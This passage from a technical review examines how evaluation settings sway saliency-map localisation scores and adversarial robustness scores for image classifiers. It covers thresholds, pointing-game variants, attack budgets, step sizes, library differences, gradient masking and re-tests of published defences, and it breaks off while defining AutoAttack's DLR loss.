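On average, almost none of the reported progress remained. Some methods still beat CAM on particular networks and datasets, but with no consistent pattern. A simple model trained on the annotated tuning images did much better than any of them, which suggests that the location labels helped more than the new methods did.

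The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the later methods. CAM has two settings to tune and SPG has eight, so 30 random combinations cover CAM's options much more thoroughly. The shared training length may also have hurt ADL. With one network on the bird images, ADL's reported score for class and box together was 52.4%, but Choe and colleagues got 39.2%, which they attribute to shorter training. When they scored only the boxes, ADL reached 75.6%, compared with a reported 75.4%, so the shortfall came from naming the species rather than finding the bird.

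Choosing the best τ on the test set makes the comparison between maps fairer, but it uses location labels again. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that such labels are typically unavailable in practice. When they selected models using class labels alone and set the threshold from the image itself, localisation became significantly worse. Substitute boxes, which need no manual annotation, brought performance close to the level reached with real boxes. A score at the best τ therefore probably overstates how well a method would work for someone without location labels.

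The journal version also tests ordinary saliency methods as localisers, after heavily blurring their maps. On OpenImages, a set of photographs with outlined objects, CAM averaged 60.5, integrated gradients 57.5, the plain gradient 54.8 and guided backpropagation 54.2. For SmoothGrad, the paper gives an average of 44.4 in the results table and 49.6 in the text, but the three scores in the table average 45.7. A blob in the centre of the image scores 46.7, so it is unclear whether SmoothGrad beats it.

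### Seven methods on skin images

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested threshold choice directly on saliency maps. The study used 500 photographs of skin lesions, 167 of them melanomas, and one ResNet-18 trained to recognise melanoma. Aksoy made maps with seven methods and compared them with lesion outlines at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. Four of the methods were versions of integrated gradients (IG). A fifth, XRAI, also builds on IG but scores whole regions of the image.

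| Method | IoU at τ = 0.3 (rank) | IoU at τ = 0.5 (rank) | IoU at τ = 0.7 (rank) | AUC-IoU (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 (1) | 0.233 (1) | 0.148 (2) | 0.184 (1) |
| LIME | 0.157 (4) | 0.157 (2) | 0.157 (1) | 0.141 (2) |
| SmoothGrad IG | 0.198 (2) | 0.110 (4) | 0.054 (4) | 0.117 (3) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 (3) | 0.127 (3) | 0.067 (3) | 0.115 (4) |
| Blur IG | 0.143 (6) | 0.079 (6) | 0.047 (5) | 0.098 (5) |
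| Guided IG | 0.151 (5) | 0.079 (5) | 0.041 (6) | 0.097 (6) |
| Plain IG | 0.090 (7) | 0.042 (7) | 0.020 (7) | 0.061 (7) |

LIME changes rank the most, moving from fourth to first as the threshold rises. The other methods move less, and plain integrated gradients ranks last at every threshold.

Aksoy also claims that the threshold can alter rankings "by over 200 percentage points", but this figure comes from the relative gap between a method's AUC-IoU and its IoU at one threshold, not from ranks. For plain integrated gradients, the gap ranges from −33% at τ = 0.3 to +203% at τ = 0.7, a swing of 236 points, but the method's rank never changes.

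LIME's IoU is the same at all three thresholds. Aksoy attributes this to LIME's use of whole image regions, but regions with different weights would drop out at different thresholds. The LIME maps had therefore probably been reduced to two values before the test. If so, a person or a default setting had already determined which regions to keep, and integrating over τ could not remove the effect of that choice. LIME's AUC-IoU is 10% lower than its constant IoU because Aksoy integrated over a range of 0.9 without dividing by 0.9. This lowers every method's score by the same proportion, so it does not change the ranking.

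The choice of images also affected the ranking. Blur IG came second on small lesions and sixth on large ones. The study shows that a threshold can change a ranking, but it has one dataset, one network and one author, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens elsewhere. Aksoy acknowledges that the results need checking on other kinds of images.

### The pointing game

The pointing game needs no binarisation threshold. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version that takes the highest-scoring pixel in a map and records a hit if it falls on an object of the right class. Maps A and B both peak on pixel 5, so both score a hit.

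Implementations differ in how close the pixel must be to the annotated object. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) accepts a point within 15 pixels of the annotation. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) describes a hit as a point inside the object and mentions no tolerance. Both papers nevertheless used TorchRay, the software library that Fong and colleagues released. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) also requires the point to be inside the object's box.

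The 15-pixel tolerance matters most for small objects. It makes the target area nearly four times as large for a square object 30 pixels wide, but only about two-thirds larger for one 100 pixels wide.

Scoring an image with several objects requires further decisions. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) compares the point with the boxes of every object in the class, so a map for "dog" needs to locate only one of five dogs. When a photograph contains several classes, Fong and colleagues make a separate map for each, so the photograph counts once per class. Rebuffi and colleagues calculate the accuracy for each class and average the results. Fong and colleagues describe dividing all hits by all attempts, although they label their results "mean accuracy". If a method scores 90% on 900 attempts for one class and 50% on 100 for another, dividing all hits by all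 attempts gives 86%, while averaging over the classes gives 70%.

A fixed guess can also score well. Fong and colleagues report that always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.6% on VOC07, a common test set, compared with 76.3% for the plain gradient on one network and 88.0% for their own method. On a harder subset, where the object is small and the image contains another class, the score for the centre point falls to 42.4%. Their method produces masks with no single highest point, so they added together masks of four sizes and blurred the sum. The choice of sizes and the amount of blur could also affect the score.

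Some comparisons mix protocols. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* tested its own method on 2,000 random images per dataset but took most of the other methods' scores from the RISE paper, so the methods may not have been tested on the same images. *A generalizable saliency map-based interpretation of model outcome* (2020) reports an average IoU under the name "pointing game". *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) defines an energy-based pointing game as the share of a map's total score that falls inside the box. On this measure, map A scores 0.92 and map B scores 0.74, the reverse of their order by AUC-IoU.

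### Comparisons with clinicians' annotations

In medicine, the annotation usually marks a disease, and researchers use the overlap to judge whether a map can show a doctor where the abnormality is. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, compared five methods with expert-drawn boxes around signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays. They measured overlap with the Dice score:

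Dice = 2|M ∩ G| / (|M| + |G|)

For a single image, Dice ranks maps in the same order as IoU but gives higher scores. An IoU of 0.5 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.67.

Arun and colleagues do not say how they binarised the maps, or whether they used a version of Dice that accepts continuous scores. Another group therefore could not recalculate the scores from the paper, even with the same networks and X-rays. Aksoy's study is more complete here because it lists all 19 thresholds.

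Arun and colleagues also ran the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues. Grad-CAM's overlap with the boxes fell sharply, while that of the other methods did not. Overlap that remains after the learned weights are randomised probably comes from the layout of the X-ray and is weak evidence of what the network learned. However, a method with little overlap to begin with has little room to fall, so the size of the drop is not a fair way to rank the methods. Maps from two separately trained copies of the same network also differed considerably, as in the retraining experiments of Woerl and colleagues.

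### When the model relies on the background

Even with every setting reported, a localisation test marks down a correct map when the network relies on the background, as with the car that a classifier recognises partly by the road. Choe and colleagues give the example of ducks, which people usually photograph on water. Patches of water can then be better evidence for the label "duck" than the duck's feet:

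p(duck | water) > p(duck | feet)

Suppose a map gives each patch exactly this probability, with 0.9 for the head, 0.6 for water and 0.4 for the feet. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. No value of τ therefore makes the map match the duck's outline, even though the map describes the evidence correctly. Choe and colleagues suggest adding training images of water without ducks, which would weaken the link between the two. This changes what the classifier learns, so it helps with finding ducks but not with explaining the original classifier.

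*Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) argues that misses in a pointing game can be the most informative cases, because they may reveal that a classifier uses the background. It still defends the test as a rough check. If established methods score highly on a network, the network probably relies on the objects to a large extent, so a new method that scores much lower is suspect.

A blob in the centre of the image overlaps the object to some extent without using the network, so good overlap alone is not evidence that a saliency map is faithful. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* therefore combines the pointing game with a faithfulness metric. If a map misses the object but altering the region it marks changes the prediction, the classifier has probably learned to use the background.

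## Which attack settings decide a robustness score?

An attack on a classifier is a program whose settings affect robust accuracy, much as a threshold affects a localisation score. As the first section explained, a search that is too weak inflates robust accuracy, and one that exceeds its budget lowers it.

The perturbation budget and the pixel scale can change robust accuracy by tens of points, and the choice of which images to count can change it by several. An attack can fail almost completely if its steps are too small to use the budget or its loss gives no usable gradient. Once an attack works properly on an ordinary network trained on adversarial examples, adding steps, a random start or a few restarts usually lowers robust accuracy by less than a point.

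### Budget, pixel scale and clipping

The attack budget, ε, can move robust accuracy across its whole range, from ordinary accuracy at a budget of zero down to zero at a large enough budget. Figures in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) suggest how fast it falls. The paper's baseline CIFAR-10 network, trained on adversarial examples, classified 82.5% of unaltered test images correctly. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it classified 48.5% correctly, an average loss of about four percentage points for every 1/255 of budget.

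The same ε means a different budget if the code applies it to standardised inputs. Standardisation subtracts a mean m from each pixel value x and divides by a standard deviation s:

z = (x − m) / s, so a change of Δz in the input is a change of s · Δz in the pixel

If the standard deviation s is 0.25, a budget of 8/255 applied to the normalised input z lets a pixel change by only 0.25 × 8/255 = 2/255. The attack still runs and gives a plausible result. If the accuracy of Pang and colleagues' network fell at a steady rate as the allowed pixel change grew, it would be about 74% at 2/255, compared with 48.5% at 8/255. To allow a pixel change of 8/255, the budget for z must be 32/255. The three colour channels often have different standard deviations, and each then needs its own budget.

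Some code rounds 8/255 (about 0.0314) to 0.031, which is about 7.9/255. If robust accuracy falls by four points per 1/255 of attack budget, the smaller budget should raise it by about 0.4 points. The effect could be larger if the attacker has to save the result as an ordinary image file, because pixels then take whole values from 0 to 255 and can change by at most 7 instead of 8. There seems to be no published test that changes only this constant on a fixed network.

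An attack must also keep pixels within their valid range. A pixel at 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1 can rise by only 0.01, whatever the budget. If the code omits this limit, the attack can use pixel values that no real image contains. Applying the limit on the wrong scale does more damage. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, valid standardised values run from −2 to 2. Clipping them to the range from 0 to 1 would turn every pixel darker than average into mid-grey, a far larger change than the budget allows.

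### Step size and number of steps

Seven steps of 1/255 from the clean image can move a pixel by at most 7/255, so they cannot reach the edge of an 8/255 budget. A pixel moves the full 7/255 only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout, and a single reversal leaves it 5/255 from its starting value. A random start puts only some pixels within reach of the edge. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255, seven of which add up to 14/255.

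PGD with small steps can be weaker than the simpler one-step attack it is meant to improve on, because the one-step attack can move straight to the limit of the allowed perturbation. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports this result for cybersecurity classifiers that take tables of standardised numbers instead of images. With ten steps, PGD became stronger as the step size rose from 0.005 to 0.10, and it overtook the one-step attack at about 0.05.

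The explanation in that paper does not fit its own numbers, because it treats ten steps of 0.01 as exactly covering a budget of 0.30 when they cover only 0.10. The total distance the steps can cover explains the pattern better. At a budget of 0.30, ten steps of 0.02 cover at most 0.20 and fall short of the edge, while ten steps of 0.05 can go well past it. The paper recommends setting the step size to ε divided by the number of steps, but this reaches the edge only if every step goes in the same direction. Carlini and colleagues advise treating a multi-step attack that does worse than a single-step one as a likely sign of a fault.

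Steps can also be too large. With a step of 16/255 and a budget of 8/255, every step sends each pixel to an edge of its allowed range, so the attack never tries the values in between. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compares step sizes from ε down to ε/75 over 150 steps, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The best step size was about ε/10 for ℓ∞, ε/4 for ℓ2 and ε/2 for ℓ1, a norm that adds up the sizes of all the changes. A step size copied from an ℓ∞ experiment is therefore likely to be too small for the other two norms.

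Other experiments also show that tuning the step size matters, but no single value was best in all of them. *WITCHcraft* (2019) shows that adjusting only the step size makes a 40-step PGD attack on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues stronger than their own version of the attack. In *ME-Net* (2019), a 100-step attack was stronger against both networks tested when it used smaller steps, such as 2/255. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by contrast, the attack on the paper's own network was stronger with steps of 0.01 than with steps of 0.007.

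Adding steps to an attack lowers accuracy most when the attack has few steps. Going from seven steps to twenty lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by about four points, but further steps have much less effect on networks of this kind. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), lengthening an attack to 100 steps, with no restarts, lowered a network's accuracy from 57.4% to 57.2%. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports only a marginal drop between 100 and 1,000 steps.

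These results do not justify using 20 steps everywhere. *Using Pre-Training* also notes that some other networks break completely when attacked with 100 steps, and Carlini and colleagues mention a case that needed a million. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. This test takes little compute, but an attack with misleading gradients can pass it, because extra steps in a useless direction don't make the attack succeed more often.

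### Random starts and restarts

Starting the attack from a random point made almost no difference in *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023). Under seven-step PGD, a robust ResNet-18 scored 43.20% with a random start and 43.27% when the attack started from the original image. With a random start, using the gradient itself instead of its sign raised the score to 44.65%. Carlini and colleagues still recommend trying random starts at least once, because a network's gradients can be misleading close to the original image.

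A few extra restarts also tend to matter little. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* reports a drop of about 0.2 points when the number of restarts rose from 5 to 20. Many more restarts may find more successful attacks. Marius Mosbach tested the network from *Using Pre-Training* with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts and measured 52.9% accuracy, compared with 57.2% without restarts. However, he used only 1,000 test images, so the difference could partly reflect which images he chose.

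Restarts need more care when a defence is itself random. Counting an image as broken after one successful restart is reasonable for a network that always gives the same answer to the same input. Suppose instead that a randomised network misclassifies a certain unaltered image 1% of the time. The chance that it makes at least one mistake in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The image would probably count as broken even if the attack did nothing. *Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* describes this problem and instead uses a statistical test to estimate the probability of a correct prediction. *ME-Net*, a defence that hides random parts of the image, reports that more restarts lowered its robust accuracy by a few percent, though some of that drop may be due to chance.

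### Loss, rounding and the image kept

PGD usually changes an image to increase the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The derivative of this loss with respect to a rival class's logit is the rival's probability, so it becomes tiny when p is very close to 1. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny value works as well as a large one until the computer rounds it to zero. After that, the image stops changing and the network appears robust.

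An attack whose loss uses class probabilities can lose its gradient when the model is very confident, and how soon this happens depends on numerical precision. With 16-bit numbers, an incorrect class's probability rounds to zero once its logit is about 17 below that of the correct class. With 32-bit numbers, the gap has to be about 100. A loss based on the difference between the two logits avoids the problem because its derivative does not shrink as confidence grows. A report that omits the loss therefore omits a setting that can decide whether the attack works at all.

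Another setting is which image the attack returns. Suppose a 20-step attack fools the network at step 12, but later steps change the image so that the network classifies it correctly again. A program that checks only the last image records a failure, even though the attack found an adversarial example at step 12. This error can only raise the measured robust accuracy. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) categorizes the ways gradient-based attacks fail and proposes six automatic indicators to detect them. Two of the failures it describes were new and affected many popular implementations.

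### Batch normalisation and resizing

In training mode, batch normalisation rescales values using the mean and variance of the current batch of images. In evaluation mode, it uses averages stored during training. If an evaluator leaves the network in training mode, the network's prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch, so robust accuracy can change with the batch size or the order of the images.

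Pang and colleagues compared the two modes only for generating the adversarial examples used in training. Across six network designs, the mode changed robust accuracy by at most 0.6 points under ten-step PGD and 0.3 points under AutoAttack. Evaluation mode raised ordinary accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points. Using the wrong mode in the final test could have a quite different effect, because both the attack and the score then depend on it.

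A robustness score can also depend on whether the attack alters the image before or after resizing. Shrinking a large photograph after the attack averages neighbouring pixels, which can remove part of the alteration. If the attack alters the smaller image instead, ε limits the changes to a different set of pixels. No controlled comparison seems to have measured the effect on the score, so a careful paper would state which image ε applies to.

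### Which images count

Suppose that a network classifies 900 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly, and 450 of those stay correct under attack. The same experiment gives three different percentages:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 450 / 1,000 | 45% |
| Attack success rate over correctly classified images | 450 / 900 | 50% |
| Total error under attack | 550 / 1,000 | 55% |

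Subtracting the 50% success rate from 100% would overestimate robust accuracy by five points. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an altered image counts as an adversarial example if the original was already misclassified. Some papers therefore use "attack success rate" for the 55% of images that are misclassified under attack.

Using part of the test set adds sampling error. If true robust accuracy is near 50%, a random sample of 1,000 images has a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points, compared with about one point for 10,000 images. Evaluating on the first 1,000 images lets other researchers use the same ones, which makes comparisons between defences more precise. But those images may not be representative of the rest, and a half-point difference would still be weak evidence that one defence is better. There appears to be no published measurement of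 how much the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 images differ from the full set.

### The same attack in different libraries

Many researchers take their attacks from shared libraries, which have to fix all these settings somewhere in their code. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested how much the choice of library matters. They compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, using the attack authors' own code and six libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvLib, ART, TorchAttacks and DeepRobust. (Their table of attacks lists 22, and their total of 815 experiments does not match their breakdown, which adds up to 650.)

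They ran all 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 networks with the full test set, and 35 of them on four ImageNet networks with 5,000 random images. The networks included undefended ones and several with different defences. Each attack kept its library's default settings, apart from a few adjustments to fit a common compute limit.

The limit was 2,000 passes through the network per image. A forward pass computes the network's output and a backward pass computes the gradient, so an attack that needs one of each per step gets 1,000 steps. The benchmark counts the passes from outside the attack's code. When an attack reaches the limit, the benchmark returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, which stops further progress. It also saves the best adversarial example found at any point, so an attack's score doesn't suffer if its last image isn't its best.

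Some attacks search for the smallest change that fools the network, while others, such as PGD, keep the change within a fixed budget, ε. To compare both kinds, Cinà and colleagues ran each fixed-budget attack at up to ten values of ε and split the 2,000 passes among those runs. They doubled ε after a failure and halved it after a success, then narrowed the range between a value that failed and one that succeeded.

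They scored the attacks with a measure called optimality. First, they plotted robust accuracy against the budget and calculated the area under the curve:

A(a) = ∫₀^ε₀ ρₐ(ε) dε

Then they compared this area with that of the best result from all the attacks combined:

ξ = ( ρ · ε₀ − A(a) ) / ( ρ · ε₀ − A(a*) )

- ρₐ(ε) is the robust accuracy under attack a with budget ε, and ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images.
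- a* is an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest successful change that any tested attack found for each image.
- ε₀ is the smallest budget at which a* reduces accuracy to zero.

For example, suppose a network classifies two images correctly, and the smallest changes that fool it are 2/255 and 4/255. In units of 1/255, ε₀ and ρ · ε₀ are both 4. Accuracy under a* is 1 up to a budget of 2 and 0.5 from 2 to 4, so the area is 3. An attack that needs changes of 3 and 4 has an area of 3.5, and its optimality is (4 − 3.5) / (4 − 3) = 0.5. At a fixed budget of 4, both attacks would reduce accuracy to zero and look equally strong.

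Cinà and colleagues average this score over the networks. The table shows some of the differences between versions of the same attack. BIM is almost the same as PGD without a random start. APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. FMN searches for the smallest successful change. Where the paper gives no average, the figure comes from its results for each network.

| Attack, norm and dataset | Stronger version | Weaker version | Gap (points) |
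|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | Foolbox, 88.3% | ART, 22.6% | 65.7 |
| APGD, ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | Authors' code, 90.9% | ART, 25.6% | 65.3 |
| APGD, ℓ2, ImageNet | AdvLib, 95.9% | Authors' code, 36.2% | 59.7 |
| APGD, ℓ∞, ImageNet | AdvLib, 97.0% | Authors' code, 39.1% | 57.9 |
| FMN, ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | AdvLib, 90.8% | Foolbox, 53.9% | 36.9 |
| PGD, ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | TorchAttacks, 83.0% | AdvLib, 54.7% | 28.3 |
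| PGD, ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | AdvLib, 93.2% | ART, 88.2% | 5.0 |

No library is best for everything. AdvLib, for example, has the strongest version of PGD under ℓ∞ and the weakest under ℓ2. In the last row, all five libraries that offer ordinary PGD with an ℓ∞ budget scored within five points of each other, which is reassuring for the many papers that use that attack. But these are points of optimality and do not translate directly into points of robust accuracy.

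The reasons for the gaps are less certain than their size. For APGD under ℓ1, Cinà and colleagues point to the number of starting points, which is five by default in ART and one in the authors' code. The extra starts use up the passes before the attack can try smaller values of ε, so ART's low score partly reflects the limit on passes. Without that limit, five starts should make an attack at a fixed ε stronger. The authors' version was also specific to the ℓ1 norm, so the two programs may differ in more than their restarts.

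For APGD on ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues note that the APGD authors' code uses cross-entropy while AdvLib uses a loss based on differences between logits. They did not swap the losses to test whether this caused the gap. The same two versions scored within about seven points of each other on every CIFAR-10 network under ℓ∞, so the loss is probably not the whole explanation. Their summary table lists similar results for the two versions on ImageNet under ℓ2, which contradicts the text. Cinà and colleagues do not explain the largest gap, which was for BIM under ℓ2, where Foolbox's version scored 95.0% and ART's 0.7% on one network.

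Rounding seems to explain another difference in scores. AdvLib has two versions of DDN, an attack that searches for small ℓ2 changes. One is labelled "NQ", probably for "no quantisation", meaning it does not round pixels to whole values. On a network that tiny changes could fool, the NQ version scored 98.0% and the other 82.4%. On a network that needed much larger changes, they scored 96.6% and 96.3%. Rounding would produce this pattern because it matters most when the necessary change is close to a single pixel level.

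### Crashes and silent failures

Cinà and colleagues announce five programming errors, but both the extended paper and the conference version of *AttackBench* describe only three:

- The original code for BB, an attack that follows the boundary between two classes, crashes if any image in the batch does not start out misclassified.
- TorchAttacks' version of DeepFool, another search for small changes, crashes on a batch if a label equals the number of classes.
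- Foolbox's version of FMN crashes during projection under ℓ0, which counts how many values have changed.

Only AdvLib lets a fixed-budget attack use a different ε for each image. Some code for two other attacks calculates the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one. This wastes computing time but is not necessarily an error.

An attack that runs without doing anything is harder to notice than one that crashes. In the detailed ℓ∞ results, TorchAttacks' version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never computed a gradient. Cinà and colleagues do not list this case among the errors. The attack's success rate on each network was the share of images that the network already misclassified, which was 5.2% for the undefended network. An evaluator who relied on this attack would have concluded that the undefended network was 94.8%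 robust.

The failure of TorchAttacks' APGD seems to depend on batch size. The main CIFAR-10 experiments processed 128 images at a time. When Cinà and colleagues ran attacks on one image at a time, TorchAttacks' APGD fooled the network on every image and was about as strong as the original, with an optimality of 98.5%. Either the library or its connection to the benchmark may be at fault. Few researchers would think to report an attack's batch size, because it should not affect the result.

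An attack that changes nothing should have an optimality of zero under the formula, but the benchmark's printed scores for TorchAttacks' APGD range from 56% to 66%. Optimality scores for attacks with low success rates may therefore be unreliable. The gaps in the table above are safer evidence because almost all of those versions eventually fooled the networks on more than 90% of images.

An attack's average score over networks can also hide failures on individual ones, so a high average doesn't guarantee that the attack will work on a new defence. FAB, an attack that searches for the nearest class boundary, scored 97.7% on the undefended CIFAR-10 network under ℓ∞ but only 0.8% on a network whose defence obscures its gradients. No attack averaged 100%, and Cinà and colleagues suggest combining several.

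*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises the benchmark and points readers to an online leaderboard, but reports no new experiments. It attributes the differences between libraries to details such as restarts and losses. It also credits AdvLib with the 90.9% for APGD under ℓ1, which the earlier paper credits to the authors' own code. In the earlier paper's results for each network, AdvLib's version averages about 81%. It is not entirely clear which program produced the 90.9%.

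### When the attack changes the comparison

A weak attack can distort a comparison by overestimating some defences more than others, as Pang and colleagues' results show. Their baseline network scored 53.6% under PGD-10 with five restarts and steps of 2/255, but 48.5% under AutoAttack, which uses a more varied set of attacks. That five-point drop is much larger than extra PGD steps typically cause on such networks.

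They also trained networks with a method that sometimes stops the attack early while making the training examples. The table compares one of these networks with the baseline.

| Test | Baseline | Early stopping of the training attack | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 82.5% | 86.6% | +4.0 |
| PGD-10 | 53.6% | 53.2% | −0.4 |
| AutoAttack | 48.5% | 46.0% | −2.5 |

The method seems to gain four points of ordinary accuracy and lose almost no robustness under PGD-10, but the robustness loss is about seven times as large under AutoAttack.

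## Why do published defences fail when others test them again?

In 2018 researchers proposed thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros before it enters the network. They reported that their CIFAR-10 network still classified 80% of images correctly under attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, repeated the original attack and also got 80%. They then wrote a better attack with the same limit on pixel changes, and accuracy fell to 30%. A network trained on adversarial examples the usual way without the encoding classified about 50% correctly under attack, so the encoding had made the network easier to fool.

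The reported number was reproducible, but the claim of robustness was wrong. Later re-tests found many more such cases.

### How a masked gradient produces a high score

Under gradient masking, the gradient gives PGD no useful direction to follow. The attack stalls or wanders, and the evaluation script counts the image as correctly classified.

One cause is that the defence includes a step with no usable derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. Pixels at 0.52 and 0.521 both become 0.5, so the derivative is zero and PGD doesn't change the pixel. But raising the pixel at 0.52 by 0.031, roughly the usual budget, gives 0.551, which rounds to 0.6, so the rounding turns a change of 0.031 into one of 0.1.

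Athalye and colleagues attack such defences with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the whole defence forwards, including the rounding step g, but calculates the gradient as if g returned its input unchanged:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The attack works because the rounded image is close to the original. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more steps.

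Randomness can also mislead an attack. If a defence resizes or pads each image at random, a gradient from one random draw may not help against the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws of the random change t:

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ]

A third cause is a very long chain of calculations, which can make the gradient extremely small or extremely large. Masking can also occur without these obvious obstacles. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in models made entirely of differentiable parts.

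Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack that ignores gradients does better than one that uses them.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not make the attack succeed more often.

The unlimited attack is a particularly clear check because a budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace any image with any other. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in voting, a ResNet-20 classifier still had 16% accuracy under one iterative attack with that budget. The researchers concluded that the cross-entropy loss was masking the gradients and refined their attack.

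Passing all five checks doesn't rule out masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the checks as a sufficient test. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network and found that the checks don't cover every case.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed that their defence could withstand an attacker who knows the network and the defence, but none gave a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues developed new attacks that defeated six of those completely and one partly. The table lists four of the seven.

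| Defence | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations such as image quilting, ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which "purifies" images with a generative model, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Some original tests left out strong enough attacks. The original paper on random resizing dismissed an attack over a wider range of random choices as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues ran it using expectation over transformation (EOT). Another defence, which drops neurons at random, was originally tested against an attack that took a single gradient step.

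Two groups that had published defences qualified their claims in correspondence. One said that image quilting might be stronger against an attacker who does not know the exact process. The other said that its method was meant for studying adversarial examples and was not a defence, although it had argued in its paper that the method was hard to evade.

The two defences without masked gradients both trained the network on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues could not refute either paper's claims. One of these defences, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under attack.

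### Adaptive attacks and thirteen more defences

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. By 2020, nearly all papers on new defences included one. That year, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested 13 defences from three leading conferences and defeated all of them. They chose the defences before knowing the results, but they chose them to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not random.

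| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the k largest signals in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes, a vote among many two-way classifiers | 57% | 5% |
| Ensemble diversity, with a budget of 0.01 | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference, which blends the input with other images | 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, with detectors that reject suspect inputs | 30% | 11% |

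Masked gradients explain only some of these results. The original attack on the ensemble-diversity defence stopped too early, after ten steps that were each a tenth of the perturbation budget. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%, and a different attack succeeded on the remaining images. Extra steps usually lower an adversarially trained network's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a drop this large suggests that the original attack had not converged.

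Other attacks had the wrong objective. The detector defence in the last row has one detector per class and uses only the one for the class it predicts. The attack in the original paper was designed to fool all the detectors at once, which is much harder than fooling one. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time and kept the best result.

They also warn against copying an adaptive attack from an earlier paper, because for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that blocks it. An adaptive attack therefore has to be designed for the defence being tested.

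Twelve of the 13 teams whose defences were tested confirmed the results, and the other did not reply. But breaking a defence does not show that the idea behind it is worthless. Mixup inference still scored 1.4 points above its baseline of 42.5%. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) revised the error-correcting codes, tested them with adaptive attacks and found the new versions more robust than ordinary ensembles.

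### AutoAttack

Designing an attack for every defence takes skill and time. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

Two of the four attacks are versions of APGD, which starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. The third, FAB, searches for the nearest class boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients.

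One version of APGD uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form:

DLR = −( z_y − max z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

- z_y is the logit of the correct class, and max z_i is the highest logit among the other classes.
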